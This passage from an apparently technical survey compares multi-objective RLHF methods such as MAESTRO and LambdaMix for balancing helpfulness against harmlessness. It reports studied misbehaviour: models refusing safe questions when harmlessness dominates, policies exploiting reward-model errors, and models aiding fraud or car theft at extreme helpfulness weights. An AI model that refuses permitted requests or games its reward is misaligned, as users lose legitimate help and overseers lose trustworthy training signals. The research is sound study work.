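| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume and mean inner product, and its lowest return is nearly twice that of Bone Soups. The differences are several times larger than the variation between seeds. In the plots, its front matches or beats that of eleven separately trained models, although the paper reports no scores for those models.

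The fifth column gives each method's highest return, calculated by adding its lowest return to the gap the paper reports between the best- and worst-served weight vectors. MAESTRO's highest return, 1.92, is below that of every method except Panacea. Its advantage therefore comes from the weights that the other methods serve badly, and someone who only wants the best-served setting would score higher with Rewarded Soups or Bone Soups.

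The KL penalty may be part of the reason. If a shared model ignored w, each of the two objectives would count for half its reward on average, while an expert's objective counts in full, so the same penalty would restrain the shared model twice as much. Lee and colleagues found that halving the penalty improved MAESTRO's fronts on HH-RLHF, but those runs also allowed the model to move further from its starting point, which could explain some of the gain.

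MAESTRO's lead is larger for humour against helpfulness. Its hypervolume is 8.87, compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups, and its lowest return is 1.08, compared with 0.67. On Reddit summaries, its hypervolume is about the same as that of Bone Soups (1.48 compared with 1.47), and its mean inner product ranks third. There is less to gain when objectives barely conflict. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries for every w, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly.

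The HH-RLHF results appear only as plots, which again put MAESTRO's front outermost, and it stayed there when other reward models rescored the answers.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. They reimplemented Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setting.

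MO-ODPO, the closest relative of MAESTRO, is missing from the table because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its results. Its fronts stayed collapsed through four epochs on Llama-2-7B, even after a search over learning rates, concentrations and penalties. They attribute this to their setting, since Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model. They reason that the labels change with w only if the model already produces responses that differ on both objectives. As with PARM, the model learns nothing about the weights from pairs on which the objectives agree. But the failure is still not fully explained, because the two reward models ranked 74% of response pairs on BeaverTails in opposite orders, so w should often change the label, unless most of those pairs compare answers to different prompts.

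### How much the adversary contributes

MAESTRO takes roughly as much compute to train as a single run of multi-objective RLHF because it conditions on weights written in the prompt. Replacing the adversary with a fixed distribution of weights would take slightly less compute, since the adversary requires eight extra responses for every 64 used in training.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with fixed distributions at concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on HH-RLHF to isolate the adversary's effect on quality. The adversary made only a modest difference for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best fixed distribution, with a concentration of 5, covered the same span, but MAESTRO had a better trade-off at each point along it. The difference was much larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the whole front. The paper reports these results only as plots. All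 three fixed distributions were also symmetric, and an asymmetric one might have performed closer to MAESTRO.

Even for helpfulness and harmlessness, the adversary means the operator doesn't have to find the right concentration by trial and error, which would take a full training run for each value. The adversary adds other settings, but the results seem less sensitive to them. Changing the sharpness of the soft ranks between 0.5 and 5 made little difference, as did replacing the soft ranks with rewards rescaled to a common range. Soft ranks are convenient mainly because nobody has to know that range in advance.

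### Changing the objectives without retraining

Since w reaches the model as text, an operator can also name an objective in the prompt that the model never trained on. Lee and colleagues prompted the model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness to balance humour against helpfulness, changing only the prompt. Its scores traced most of a Pareto front. The starting model barely changed its answers when given the same prompts, and its scores covered a range four to five times smaller. The reverse transfer, from humour and helpfulness to helpfulness and harmlessness, also worked.

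Panacea and PARM can't do this, because each objective has its own learned parameters and a new objective has none. UniARM starts from written descriptions, but its adapter learns how to use the particular vectors it trains on. Helpfulness appeared in both pairs that Lee and colleagues tested, so each transfer introduced only one new objective.

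## LambdaMix: one adapter per objective, trained together

Rewarded Soups trains one expert per objective and mixes their parameters only afterwards, so it never evaluates a mixture during training. LambdaMix, a 2026 method from Karouzos and Aletras, also mixes during training. It keeps one low-rank adapter per objective, blends the adapters according to w, and trains them on responses the blended model generates. The finished model has the same form as a Rewarded Soup made from adapters, and only the training differs. Most of LambdaMix's components come from two earlier methods.

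### Conditional Language Policy

Wang and colleagues moved the mixing step into the training loop in 2024 with Conditional Language Policy, or CLP. They divide the language model's parameters into a shared part, which is the same for every w, and a conditioned part, which has one copy per objective:

$$\theta(w) = \big(\theta_{\text{shared}},\; w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2\big)$$

Each training step draws a w, builds the matching model, samples responses from it, and applies reinforcement learning to the sum of the rewards weighted by the same w. If the conditioned part is the whole network and training draws only (1, 0) and (0, 1), CLP becomes Rewarded Soups.

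The conditioned part can be the whole network, the attention parameters, or just the final layer, which turns the network's features into token probabilities. Another version puts w in the prompt instead of conditioning any parameters. On two summarization datasets, conditioning the whole network or its attention parameters gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, and both versions responded to w more than the prompt version did.

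Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused the design in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* to control a different setting, the fraction of worst responses that training focuses on. Mixing parameters again worked better than writing the setting in the prompt. Conditioning the attention parameters was only slightly better than conditioning the final layer, whereas the advantage was clear in CLP.

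Their version also relaxes a limit of CLP, Panacea, PARM and UniARM, in which the models for different weights all lie on a straight line in parameter space. A small learned network outputs the mixing coefficients, so with several sets of conditioned parameters the models can lie on a curve. With a single set, which allows only a line, scores were 7.6% lower than with five, though part of that gap may reflect having fewer parameters. Going from five sets to 16 raised scores by only 0.4%.

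### PaLoRA: adapters in place of copies

A full copy of the conditioned parameters for every objective takes up a lot of memory. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2025), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, solved this problem for image models by giving each task a low-rank adapter. In their method, PaLoRA, every layer has the form

$$W(w) = W_0 + s\,\big(w_1\,\mathbf{B}_1\mathbf{A}_1 + w_2\,\mathbf{B}_2\mathbf{A}_2\big)$$

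where s is a fixed scale, and the same w also weights the losses of the tasks. Chen and Kwok, who developed Pareto Merging, proposed a similar combination of a main network and several low-rank matrices at about the same time, in *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure*.

The tasks on CityScapes, a set of street images, were to label every pixel and to estimate depth. PaMaL, an earlier method from the same team, keeps a full copy of the model for each task, which doubled the number of parameters. PaLoRA increased the number by 4.2% and scored better on all four accuracy measures.

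Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested whether each adapter had specialized. They used images containing two digits, one at the upper left and one at the lower right, and subtracted one adapter while adding the other. With coefficients of (1, −1), the network recognized the upper-left digit 94.8% of the time, but accuracy on the lower-right digit fell to 58.7%, from 95.3% at equal weights. With (−1, 1), accuracy fell to 46.9% on the upper-left digit and 81.2% on the lower-right. The adapters had therefore specialized, though not completely.

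PaLoRA replaces random preference vectors with a fixed schedule. When training draws one random w per batch, several draws in a row may favour the same task, leaving the other with almost no training. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead spread the vectors evenly over the range, starting with all of them near equal weights and gradually moving them towards the vertices. They reason that networks learn general features first and specialize later. Random sampling sometimes reached a high hypervolume, but often with many dominated points, while the fixed schedule gave a more even front.

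### How LambdaMix trains

LambdaMix applies PaLoRA's formula to a frozen language model, using adapters of rank 8, and trains the adapters with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a number that measures how much better it did than the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Because GRPO compares responses with the group's average, it doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

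One update of LambdaMix goes as follows:

1. Take the next w from the schedule and mix the adapters accordingly.
2. Sample eight responses to each of eight prompts from the mixed model.
3. Score every response for helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. Standardize each reward within the group of eight, then add the two results using w.
5. Standardize these sums across all 64 responses to get the advantages.
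6. Update the adapters, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The vector w thus sets both the mixture of adapters that generates the responses and the weighting of the rewards used to score them. When both weights are positive, each adapter is trained on both rewards. At a vertex, one adapter has zero weight and stays unchanged.

The schedule cycles through four target vectors a, namely (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw that stays the same throughout. At update number t, out of 500, the weight on objective i is

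$$w_i = \frac{(a_i + 10^{-8})^{t/150}}{(a_1 + 10^{-8})^{t/150} + (a_2 + 10^{-8})^{t/150}}$$

The exponent starts at zero, so every vector initially gives equal weights. The range then widens quickly, with the target (1, 0) producing a helpfulness weight of 0.86 by update 15 and 0.98 by update 30. For most of training, half the updates use weights very close to a vertex, where LambdaMix trains much like Rewarded Soups, and a quarter use exactly equal weights.

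Only the fourth vector spends much time in between. If the draw were (0.7, 0.3), the vector would start at equal weights, pass through (0.7, 0.3) at update 150 and end near (0.94, 0.06). It can never cross to the other side of equal weights. After the first few updates, LambdaMix therefore gets almost no direct training on mixed weights on one side of the range, so its behaviour there depends on interpolation between the vertex and the centre.

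### What "equal weight" means after normalization

Standardizing each reward separately comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards first and standardizes only the total. The example below compares the two methods on three responses to one risky request, with made-up rewards and equal weights. For simplicity, these responses are the whole batch.

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
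|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmlessness reward | −8 | 4 | 10 |
| Weighted sum of raw rewards | −2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| **Advantage from raw rewards** | −1.14 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Standardized helpfulness | 0.76 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| Standardized harmlessness | −1.09 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum of standardized rewards | −0.17 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| **Advantage from standardized rewards** | −0.65 | 1.15 | −0.50 |

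Training favours the refusal most with raw rewards, but with standardized rewards it favours the partial answer and makes the refusal less likely. Both objectives have a weight of 0.5 in each case, but harmlessness varies about 3.5 times as much as helpfulness in this group, so it dominates the raw sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this as GRPO's bias towards high-variance rewards. Standardizing removes the bias here by making one point of helpfulness count as much as about 3.5 points of harmlessness, which is equivalent to weighting the raw rewards by roughly 0.78 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness.

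The conversion between harmlessness and helpfulness points changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the user asks about baking bread, and the responses vary as much in helpfulness as before, but their harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. A tenth of a point of harmlessness now counts as much as 2.65 points of helpfulness, even if the difference is only noise in the reward model. After normalization, equal weights give the two objectives equal influence when the model's current responses to a prompt are compared with each other. As Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge, the update need not correspond to any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

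Separate normalization also keeps the advantage small when the weights barely favor one objective. Suppose the rewards are yes-or-no, and one of two responses earns only the helpfulness reward while the other earns only the harmlessness reward. GRPO gives the helpful response an advantage of 0.71 at both w = (0.51, 0.49) and w = (0.99, 0.01), because dividing by the standard deviation of the total scales any difference to the same size. GDPO's method gives it 0.014 at the first weighting and 0.69 at the second. The later standardization across the batch enlarges small advantages again if every prompt produces such a conflict, but if the objectives agree on some prompts, those prompts keep the larger advantages.

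On PKU-SafeRLHF, separate normalization raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on all four models that Karouzos and Aletras tested, for example from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. In the paper's diagram, the version without separate normalization passes the weighted raw rewards directly to the batch step. If the diagram is accurate, that version also loses the comparison between responses to the same prompt, and some of the gain may come from restoring it.

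Normalization had mixed results on other tasks. On grade-school math problems with added instructions, such as a 40-word limit, it helped two models and hurt two. It hurt both models tested on rewriting comments to hide personal details. The rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so there is less imbalance to correct, and normalization may shift the balance in an unhelpful direction.

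No form of scaling guarantees that a model follows the weights assigned to its objectives. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. That works better for their tasks, such as solving a problem correctly and briefly, than for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Refusing is the easy skill here, but a rule that rewarded harmlessness only in helpful answers would never reward a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine.

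### Helpfulness and harmlessness on four models

Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix on three Qwen models from Alibaba and on Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They scored one answer to each of 1,354 test prompts at each of eleven preference vectors. To compute hypervolume, they rescaled both scores so that −9 became 0 and 9 became 1, and used (0, 0) as the reference point. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective as w varies.

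| Model | HV, LambdaMix | HV, prompt conditioning | HV, HoE | Helpfulness span, LambdaMix | Helpfulness span, prompt conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.784 | 3.74 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 1.11 | 0.42 |

LambdaMix has the highest hypervolume of any method on the three Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B, it scores 0.8735, and the next best method, prompt conditioning, scores 0.7760. The untuned model scores 0.685, so LambdaMix improves on it by about twice as much as prompt conditioning does. Much of this improvement comes from better answers rather than a wider range of trade-offs. At w = (0.4, 0.6), LambdaMix scores 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness, and this single point dominates an area of 0.789, more than prompt conditioning's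 entire front.

The exception is Olmo 3 7B, where HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts) does better, with a helpfulness span of 6.11 compared with 3.74 for LambdaMix. HoE first trains one adapter for each objective, adds a merged version of the two, and then trains a router that chooses which of these to combine. According to the paper's abstract, LambdaMix beats all "conditioned and policy merging baselines" on this task, but that is true only because the paper puts HoE in a separate category. Olmo was the only one of the four models that had not already been tuned as an assistant, which may have given separate experts more room to diverge. Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea on base models for a similar reason.

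Reversals, the cases where an objective's score falls as its weight rises, show whether a user can rely on the direction of a change. Eleven vectors give ten steps per objective, which makes 80 steps for two objectives and four models. Adding up the paper's counts gives these totals:

| Method | Reversals in 80 steps |
|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 5 |
| Rewarded Soups (linear interpolation) | 18 |
| HoE | 27 |
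| Prompt conditioning | 30 |
| Panacea | 38 |

We would expect about 40 reversals if w had no effect and the scores varied at random, so Panacea's 38 suggests that this version hardly responded to w. LambdaMix had no reversals on Olmo and one on each of the two larger Qwen models. Its other three were all on Qwen3-4B, in harmlessness, where its scores spanned only 0.32 points. The count ignores the size of a reversal, so chance can easily produce reversals when scores span such a narrow range.

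Some of the competing methods may have done poorly because they were barely trained. Every method used a learning rate of one millionth and stopped after 500 updates. LambdaMix starts with random values in **A** that are about ten times as large as those in Panacea's matrices. Since an adapter's update is a product of matrices, a step of the same size in one matrix has a bigger effect when the values in the other are larger. Panacea's hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B was 0.691, hardly above the untuned model's 0.685, and this result is better evidence about the training settings than about Panacea's design.

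The prompt-conditioned model was also at a disadvantage because its prompts named the objectives "pku_helpfulness" and "pku_harmlessness" and gave their weights without explaining them. MAESTRO's prompts describe each objective in words.

### Why the mixture and the reward weights must vary together

To find out what each use of w contributes, Karouzos and Aletras trained three more versions on Qwen3.5-9B with the same adapters and starting values. One varied the adapter mixture but kept the reward weights equal, another varied the reward weights but kept the mixture equal, and the third kept both equal. They tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

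| What w varied during training | HV | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights (LambdaMix) | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the mixture weights or only the reward weights gives about as little control as varying neither, because nothing then ties a particular adapter to a particular objective. In the model, the first adapter is multiplied by its mixture weight, m₁. In the update, the helpfulness reward is multiplied by v₁ and the harmlessness reward by v₂. To a first approximation, helpfulness therefore influences the first adapter in proportion to m₁v₁, and harmlessness influences it in proportion to m₁v₂.

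In LambdaMix, the mixture and the reward weights are both w, so these products are w₁² and w₁w₂. Averaged over (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), they are about 0.42 and 0.08, which gives helpfulness five times as much influence as harmlessness on the first adapter. The ratio is reversed for the second adapter. Raising the weight on helpfulness at inference then adds more of the adapter trained mostly on helpfulness.

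If only the mixture varies, v₁ and v₂ are both 0.5, and the two objectives influence each adapter equally. Training pushes every mixture towards the same balance, so the best result is a model that ignores w. If only the reward weights vary, the same equal blend of the two adapters always writes the responses. Successive updates move the model in different directions, but each update affects both adapters alike, so they never acquire separate roles.

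The same pattern appeared on the other two tasks. On the mathematics problems, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.287 with LambdaMix, 0.050 when only the mixture varied, and 0.017 when only the reward weights varied.

The ablation is much less clear about what raises hypervolume. The version that varied neither scored 0.820, beating every competing method on this model, even though it amounts to ordinary GDPO training at equal weights with two adapters instead of one. Karouzos and Aletras trained five separate GDPO models with one adapter each, and together these reached only 0.741. Something about LambdaMix's adapters or their starting values therefore helps regardless of w, and varying the preference vector adds only another 0.053. The gain in control is easier to attribute to varying the preference vector, since the span grew more than tenfold with everything else unchanged.

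### Runs, completions and stored parameters

Because the 500 updates use 64 responses each, one LambdaMix run generates 32,000 responses, or completions. The paper gives these costs for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Training runs | Completions | Stored adapter parameters | Preference vectors served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
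| Merging two experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Five separate models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

LambdaMix needs a fifth as many completions as the five separate models and two-fifths of their storage. Covering all eleven test vectors with separate models would take 352,000 completions. The separate models also did worse. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the GDPO model trained at those weights. However, separate training can do better than these five models did with 32,000 completions each, since the two-adapter version with fixed weights scored much higher on the same budget.

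The storage saving is small in absolute terms, since even 33.1 million parameters are under 0.4% of a 9-billion-parameter model. The number of completions matters more because generating them takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, although the paper does not compare running times. If a user always uses the same w, an operator can merge the mixed adapters into the base model.

LambdaMix needs another full adapter for each new objective, so ten objectives would take about 66 million parameters, whereas Panacea adds only one pair of columns per matrix for each. Karouzos and Aletras tested no more than two objectives at a time. They leave testing more to future work, along with whether the mixture and the reward weights have to match exactly.

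## What goes wrong at extreme weights

An extreme preference gives one objective all or nearly all of the weight. At a vertex such as w = (1, 0), harmlessness doesn't count, so a harmful answer scores the same as an equally helpful safe one. Near a vertex, at (0.95, 0.05) for example, both objectives count, but the model may have had little training on such weights. Weights such as (1.5, −0.5) are outside the trained range, but several of the methods still accept them and produce a model.

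### Ties at a vertex

Suppose a risky request has two full answers that both score 10 for helpfulness. The first scores 0 for harmlessness, and the second scores 6 because it leaves out a dangerous detail that the user didn't need. With all the weight on helpfulness, w = (1, 0), both weighted sums are 10, so either answer maximizes the sum. But the first answer is only weakly Pareto optimal, because the second is equally helpful and more harmless. Any positive weight on harmlessness breaks the tie in favor of the second answer. At w = (0.99, 0.01), for example, the sums are 9.90 and 9.96.

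Exact ties are rare with real reward models, but near-ties cause the same problem. With weights (1, 0), an answer scoring (10.01, 0) beats one scoring (10, 6), although the 0.01 difference is probably noise. The problem also occurs with weights (0, 1), where the curt refusal from the earlier example, scoring (0, 10), ties with the polite one, scoring (2, 10).

Lee and colleagues state this exception for zero weights, but Lin and colleagues call the solution for a given w Pareto optimal without stating it. Zhong and colleagues' theorem covers "almost every preference". With two objectives, the vertices are two points among infinitely many, so the theorem can hold even if the model fails at both. Those two points matter more in practice because they are two of the eleven vectors in the usual test and the easiest settings for a user to ask for.

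A KL penalty makes the optimum unique but does not favour the safer answer. At (1, 0), the exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r₁/β). The two full answers have the same r₁, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change. If the starting model writes the more harmful answer nine times as often as the other, the tuned model does too.

A small weight on harmlessness multiplies the odds of the safer answer by exp(6w₂/β). The table shows how often the exact solution picks the safer of the two answers, starting from 10%:

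| Weight on harmlessness | β = 0.02 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 13% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 33% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 69% |

Panacea's KL coefficient is 0.02 and MAESTRO's is 0.2, although their rewards are on different scales. With a strong penalty, the starting model's behavior still affects the result at weights some distance from the vertex.

Breaking ties reduces helpfulness only slightly. If harmlessness scores lie between 0 and 10, the best answer at (0.99, 0.01) is at most 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.1 points, less helpful than the most helpful one. But tie-breaking only removes harm that brings no extra helpfulness. In the earlier example, the full answer C at (10, 0) is Pareto optimal when the alternatives are the refusal at (0, 10) and the partial answer at (6, 8), so a model that picks C at w = (1, 0) is applying the weights correctly.

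### How close training comes to the vertices

Training at a weight of 0.999 produces nearly the same behaviour as training at a weight of 1, so how often a method draws weights near a vertex matters more than whether it draws the vertex exactly, which has zero probability under a continuous distribution. With uniform draws, the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.99 about 1% of the time, or about 300 times in one pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails prompts that Lee and colleagues used. With a Dirichlet concentration of 5, it exceeds 0.99 about once in 80 million draws.

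Other methods train at the vertices by design or by accident. MO-ODPO rounds its weights to one decimal place, so a uniform draw above 0.95 becomes exactly 1, and each vertex comes up about 5% of the time. Zhong and colleagues deliberately oversample the vertices. When the LambdaMix schedule targets a vertex, the smaller weight never quite reaches zero, but it falls to about 10⁻⁸ by update 150 and below 10⁻²⁶ by the end of training, which is effectively zero.

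In LambdaMix, a zero weight also switches off the corresponding adapter. At w = (1, 0), the adapted matrix is the frozen matrix plus the helpfulness adapter, so any remaining caution has to come from the base model or from what the helpfulness adapter learned about harmlessness while training at mixed weights.

Panacea and PARM keep a shared component at every w. This may explain why Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea shifted both reward distributions upwards from the starting model's for any preference vector. Even with zero weight on harmlessness, Panacea's answers were therefore no less harmless than the starting model's. However, the starting model had no specific safety training, so this comparison is a weak test of harmlessness.

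### What the models answered

Published examples show how extreme weights affect individual answers, but they can't show how often failures happen, because the researchers chose the prompts.

| Method and request | All weight on helpfulness | Equal weights | All weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM, insurance fraud | Suggests ways to deceive an insurer | Gives mostly lawful advice, framed as not getting caught | Rejects the request and suggests legal ways to save |
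| Panacea, car theft | Lists methods and adds advice on prevention | Lists methods | Declines |
| MAESTRO, animals to hunt for fun | Names animals | Names animals and mentions licences | Declines |
| LambdaMix, manipulation in marketing | Explains a pricing tactic, with an ethical caveat | Explains a scarcity tactic and warns against faking it | Declines and offers ethical strategies |

PARM and Panacea both help with a crime when all the weight is on helpfulness. Zhong and colleagues print Panacea's answers at five settings, and the model declines only when helpfulness has no weight. At w = (0.25, 0.75), with three-quarters of the weight on harmlessness, it still lists several ways to steal a car. The paper presents the four answers after the refusal as increasingly concerned with preventing theft, but all four include the methods.

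Another of their examples uses three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The user asks where to find a well-known manual of illegal instructions. The model declines when the weight is split between harmlessness and conciseness, but briefly says where to look when all the weight is on conciseness. Putting all the weight on an innocuous-sounding objective like conciseness leaves none for harmlessness, just as putting it all on helpfulness does.

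The LambdaMix example doesn't follow the weights in order. Karouzos and Aletras give these scores for the three answers about marketing:

| w | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| (1, 0) | 8.0 | 7.8 |

For this prompt, harmlessness falls from 10.6 to 5.8 as the helpfulness weight rises, then recovers to 7.8. The answer at equal weights scores lower on both objectives than the answer with all the weight on helpfulness, so no preference vector would rank it higher. Across the test set, however, the same model's mean harmlessness never fell between neighbouring settings when the harmlessness weight rose, so a correct trend in the averages does not guarantee one for each prompt. Testing only the two extreme weights on this prompt would miss the least harmless of the three answers.

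LambdaMix's answer at full helpfulness is milder than PARM's and Panacea's. The starting model may explain this, since LambdaMix started here from Qwen3.5-9B, which had already been trained as an assistant, while Panacea started from a base model trained only to follow instructions. That would fit the KL analysis, in which the starting model determines whatever the preference weights don't. But a question about marketing tactics is also less dangerous than one about fraud or theft, and the three methods train differently, so these examples can't show whether the starting model is the cause.

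### Over-optimizing a single reward model

At a vertex, where one objective has all the weight, training rewards whatever that objective's reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Bai and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit errors in the reward model that trains it, and a simple calculation suggests that this exploitation should be worse at a vertex than at equal weights.

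Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, with both normally distributed over the starting model's responses. If the error has variance s², the exact KL solution at w = (1, 0) inflates the helpfulness score by s²/β, because training favours high-scoring responses, some of which score high through error. At equal weights, each error counts for half as much, so each score is inflated by only s²/(2β). With s = 1 and β = 0.2, the inflation is 5 points at w = (1, 0) and 2.5 at equal weights. Real errors are not normal, and two reward models trained on similar data may share them, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

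Lee and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when most of the weight was on harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them low scores. When the second model was used for scoring, putting more weight on harmlessness made answers both less helpful and less harmless across the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front.

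The training data are a likely cause. The harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF come from people trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a refusal is often the better response. A reward model can learn to favour refusals in general without learning which requests are dangerous. Bai and colleagues described this failure in their early models, and putting all the weight on harmlessness brings it back. Giving helpfulness some weight counteracts it, because refusing a harmless request, such as one to discuss yogurt, lowers the helpfulness score.

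Lee and colleagues' own example suggests that the problem does occur on BeaverTails, although they write that it doesn't arise there, where the prompts are genuinely harmful and refusal is the correct response. The question about animals to hunt for fun comes from the BeaverTails task, and it has a lawful answer, which the model gives at equal weights. The problem may well be rarer on BeaverTails.

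### Settings that change nothing

A control can also fail by doing nothing over part of its range. Karouzos and Aletras found this in their rewriting task, where the model removes clues about a person's age, occupation or other details from a comment while keeping its wording. With separately normalized rewards, five of the eleven settings on Qwen3.6-27B had identical mean scores and kept nearly all of the original wording. They suggest that different adapter mixtures produced the same rewrites there because the model always picked the most likely next token.

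Without separate normalization, all eleven settings gave different scores, but the scores for removing clues moved in the wrong direction three times. The paper treats the normalized version as giving more consistent control because it had no reversals. But identical scores can't count as a reversal, so part of this consistency may come from changes in the setting that don't affect the score.

A plateau can be correct behavior. With the three answers A (0, 10), B (6, 8) and C (10, 0), a model that follows the weights perfectly gives A at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, B from 0.3 to 0.6, and C from 0.7 to 1. The user sees three answers across eleven settings. Averaging over many prompts smooths out these jumps because the switch comes at a different weight for each prompt, but each user still experiences the control one prompt at a time. An evaluator would have to know whether a better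 answer exists for the requested weights to tell a correct plateau from a faulty one.

The wording of the prompt can affect how much of the range of weights works. When Lee and colleagues left the descriptions of the objectives out of MAESTRO's prompt, the model did not reach as far towards the extremes, and the reduction was larger for humour against helpfulness than for harmlessness against helpfulness. They attribute the difference to a stronger conflict between humour and helpfulness. Their measurements on BeaverTails suggest the opposite, since the reward models for humour and helpfulness agreed on 36% of response pairs, and those for harmlessness and helpfulness on only 26%.

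The content of the descriptions seems a better explanation. The humour description calls for brief, casual replies and quick clarifying questions, which is closer to what the humour classifier rewards than to what most people mean by funny. Without that description, "100% humorous" is a poor guide to what will score well. The descriptions of harmlessness and helpfulness add less to the plain meaning of those words.

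### Requests outside the trained range

Preference weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, but a request can break either rule. An affine mixture such as (1.5, −0.5) sums to 1 but can include a negative weight, while a scaled request such as (2, 2) sums to 4. Panacea, PARM and LambdaMix compute their parameters by multiplying and adding, so they will return a model for any numbers. MAESTRO would receive a prompt with "150%" for one objective, which never appeared in training. Methods that put target scores in the prompt have a similar limit, because the model has no examples of scores above the highest in its training data.

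Extrapolation magnifies errors. With a dominant weight of 0.6, for example, Bone Soups reaches (1, 0) by taking three times its first model minus twice its second. If the two models' parameters have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in the result is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, times as large. With a dominant weight of 0.7, the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75, and the factor drops to 1.9. Averaging the two models equally reduces the error to about 0.7 times its size in either model.

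Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups' front collapsed for some values of the dominant weight, especially 0.6, and they used 0.7 in their comparisons. The collapse at 0.6 fits this calculation, but they didn't test the cause. Models trained on 60–40 mixtures are also more alike than models trained on 70–30 mixtures, which makes it harder to recover the difference between the objectives.

A negative weight on harmlessness rewards harmful answers. At w = (1, 0), how harmful an answer is doesn't affect training, but at (1.5, −0.5) a more harmful answer scores higher than an equally helpful safe one. Shi and colleagues saw this effect when they tested multi-objective decoding with weights of 5 and −4. In LambdaMix, a negative weight would subtract part of the harmlessness adapter. Karouzos and Aletras didn't test this, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found that subtracting one task's adapter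 in an image model sharply lowered accuracy on that task.

Requests whose weights sum to more than 1 have given mixed results. Panacea still produced readable answers when Zhong and colleagues multiplied its weights by 8, but the objectives in that test were humour, helpfulness and conciseness, so it isn't evidence about harm. Karouzos and Aletras tested a milder version by merging two separately trained adapters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They chose each adapter's coefficient independently from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so 20 of the 25 pairs don't sum to 1.

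On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a single pair of scores beat or matched all the others on both objectives. The paper doesn't report which coefficients produced it, but the most likely candidate is (1, 1), which applies both adapters at full strength. Hypervolume on Qwen3.5-9B was 0.760, compared with 0.743 when the coefficients had to sum to 1, as is usual. On these models, that constraint seems to have weakened both adapters for no benefit. A preference vector sets only the balance between objectives, so the total strength of the update is a separate choice.

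### Capping the weight on helpfulness

An operator who wants to prevent harmful answers might cap the weight on helpfulness. With the scores above and a cap of 0.6, the weighted sums at the cap are 4 for the refusal (A), 6.8 for the safe partial answer (B) and 6 for the full answer (C), so B wins. C wins only at weights above two-thirds, which the cap rules out.

This depends on how helpful the harmful answer is. If C scored 20 for helpfulness instead of 10, it would win at any weight above about 0.36. In general, if C has a helpfulness score of H and a harmlessness score of 0, it beats B when

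$$u > \frac{8}{H+2}$$

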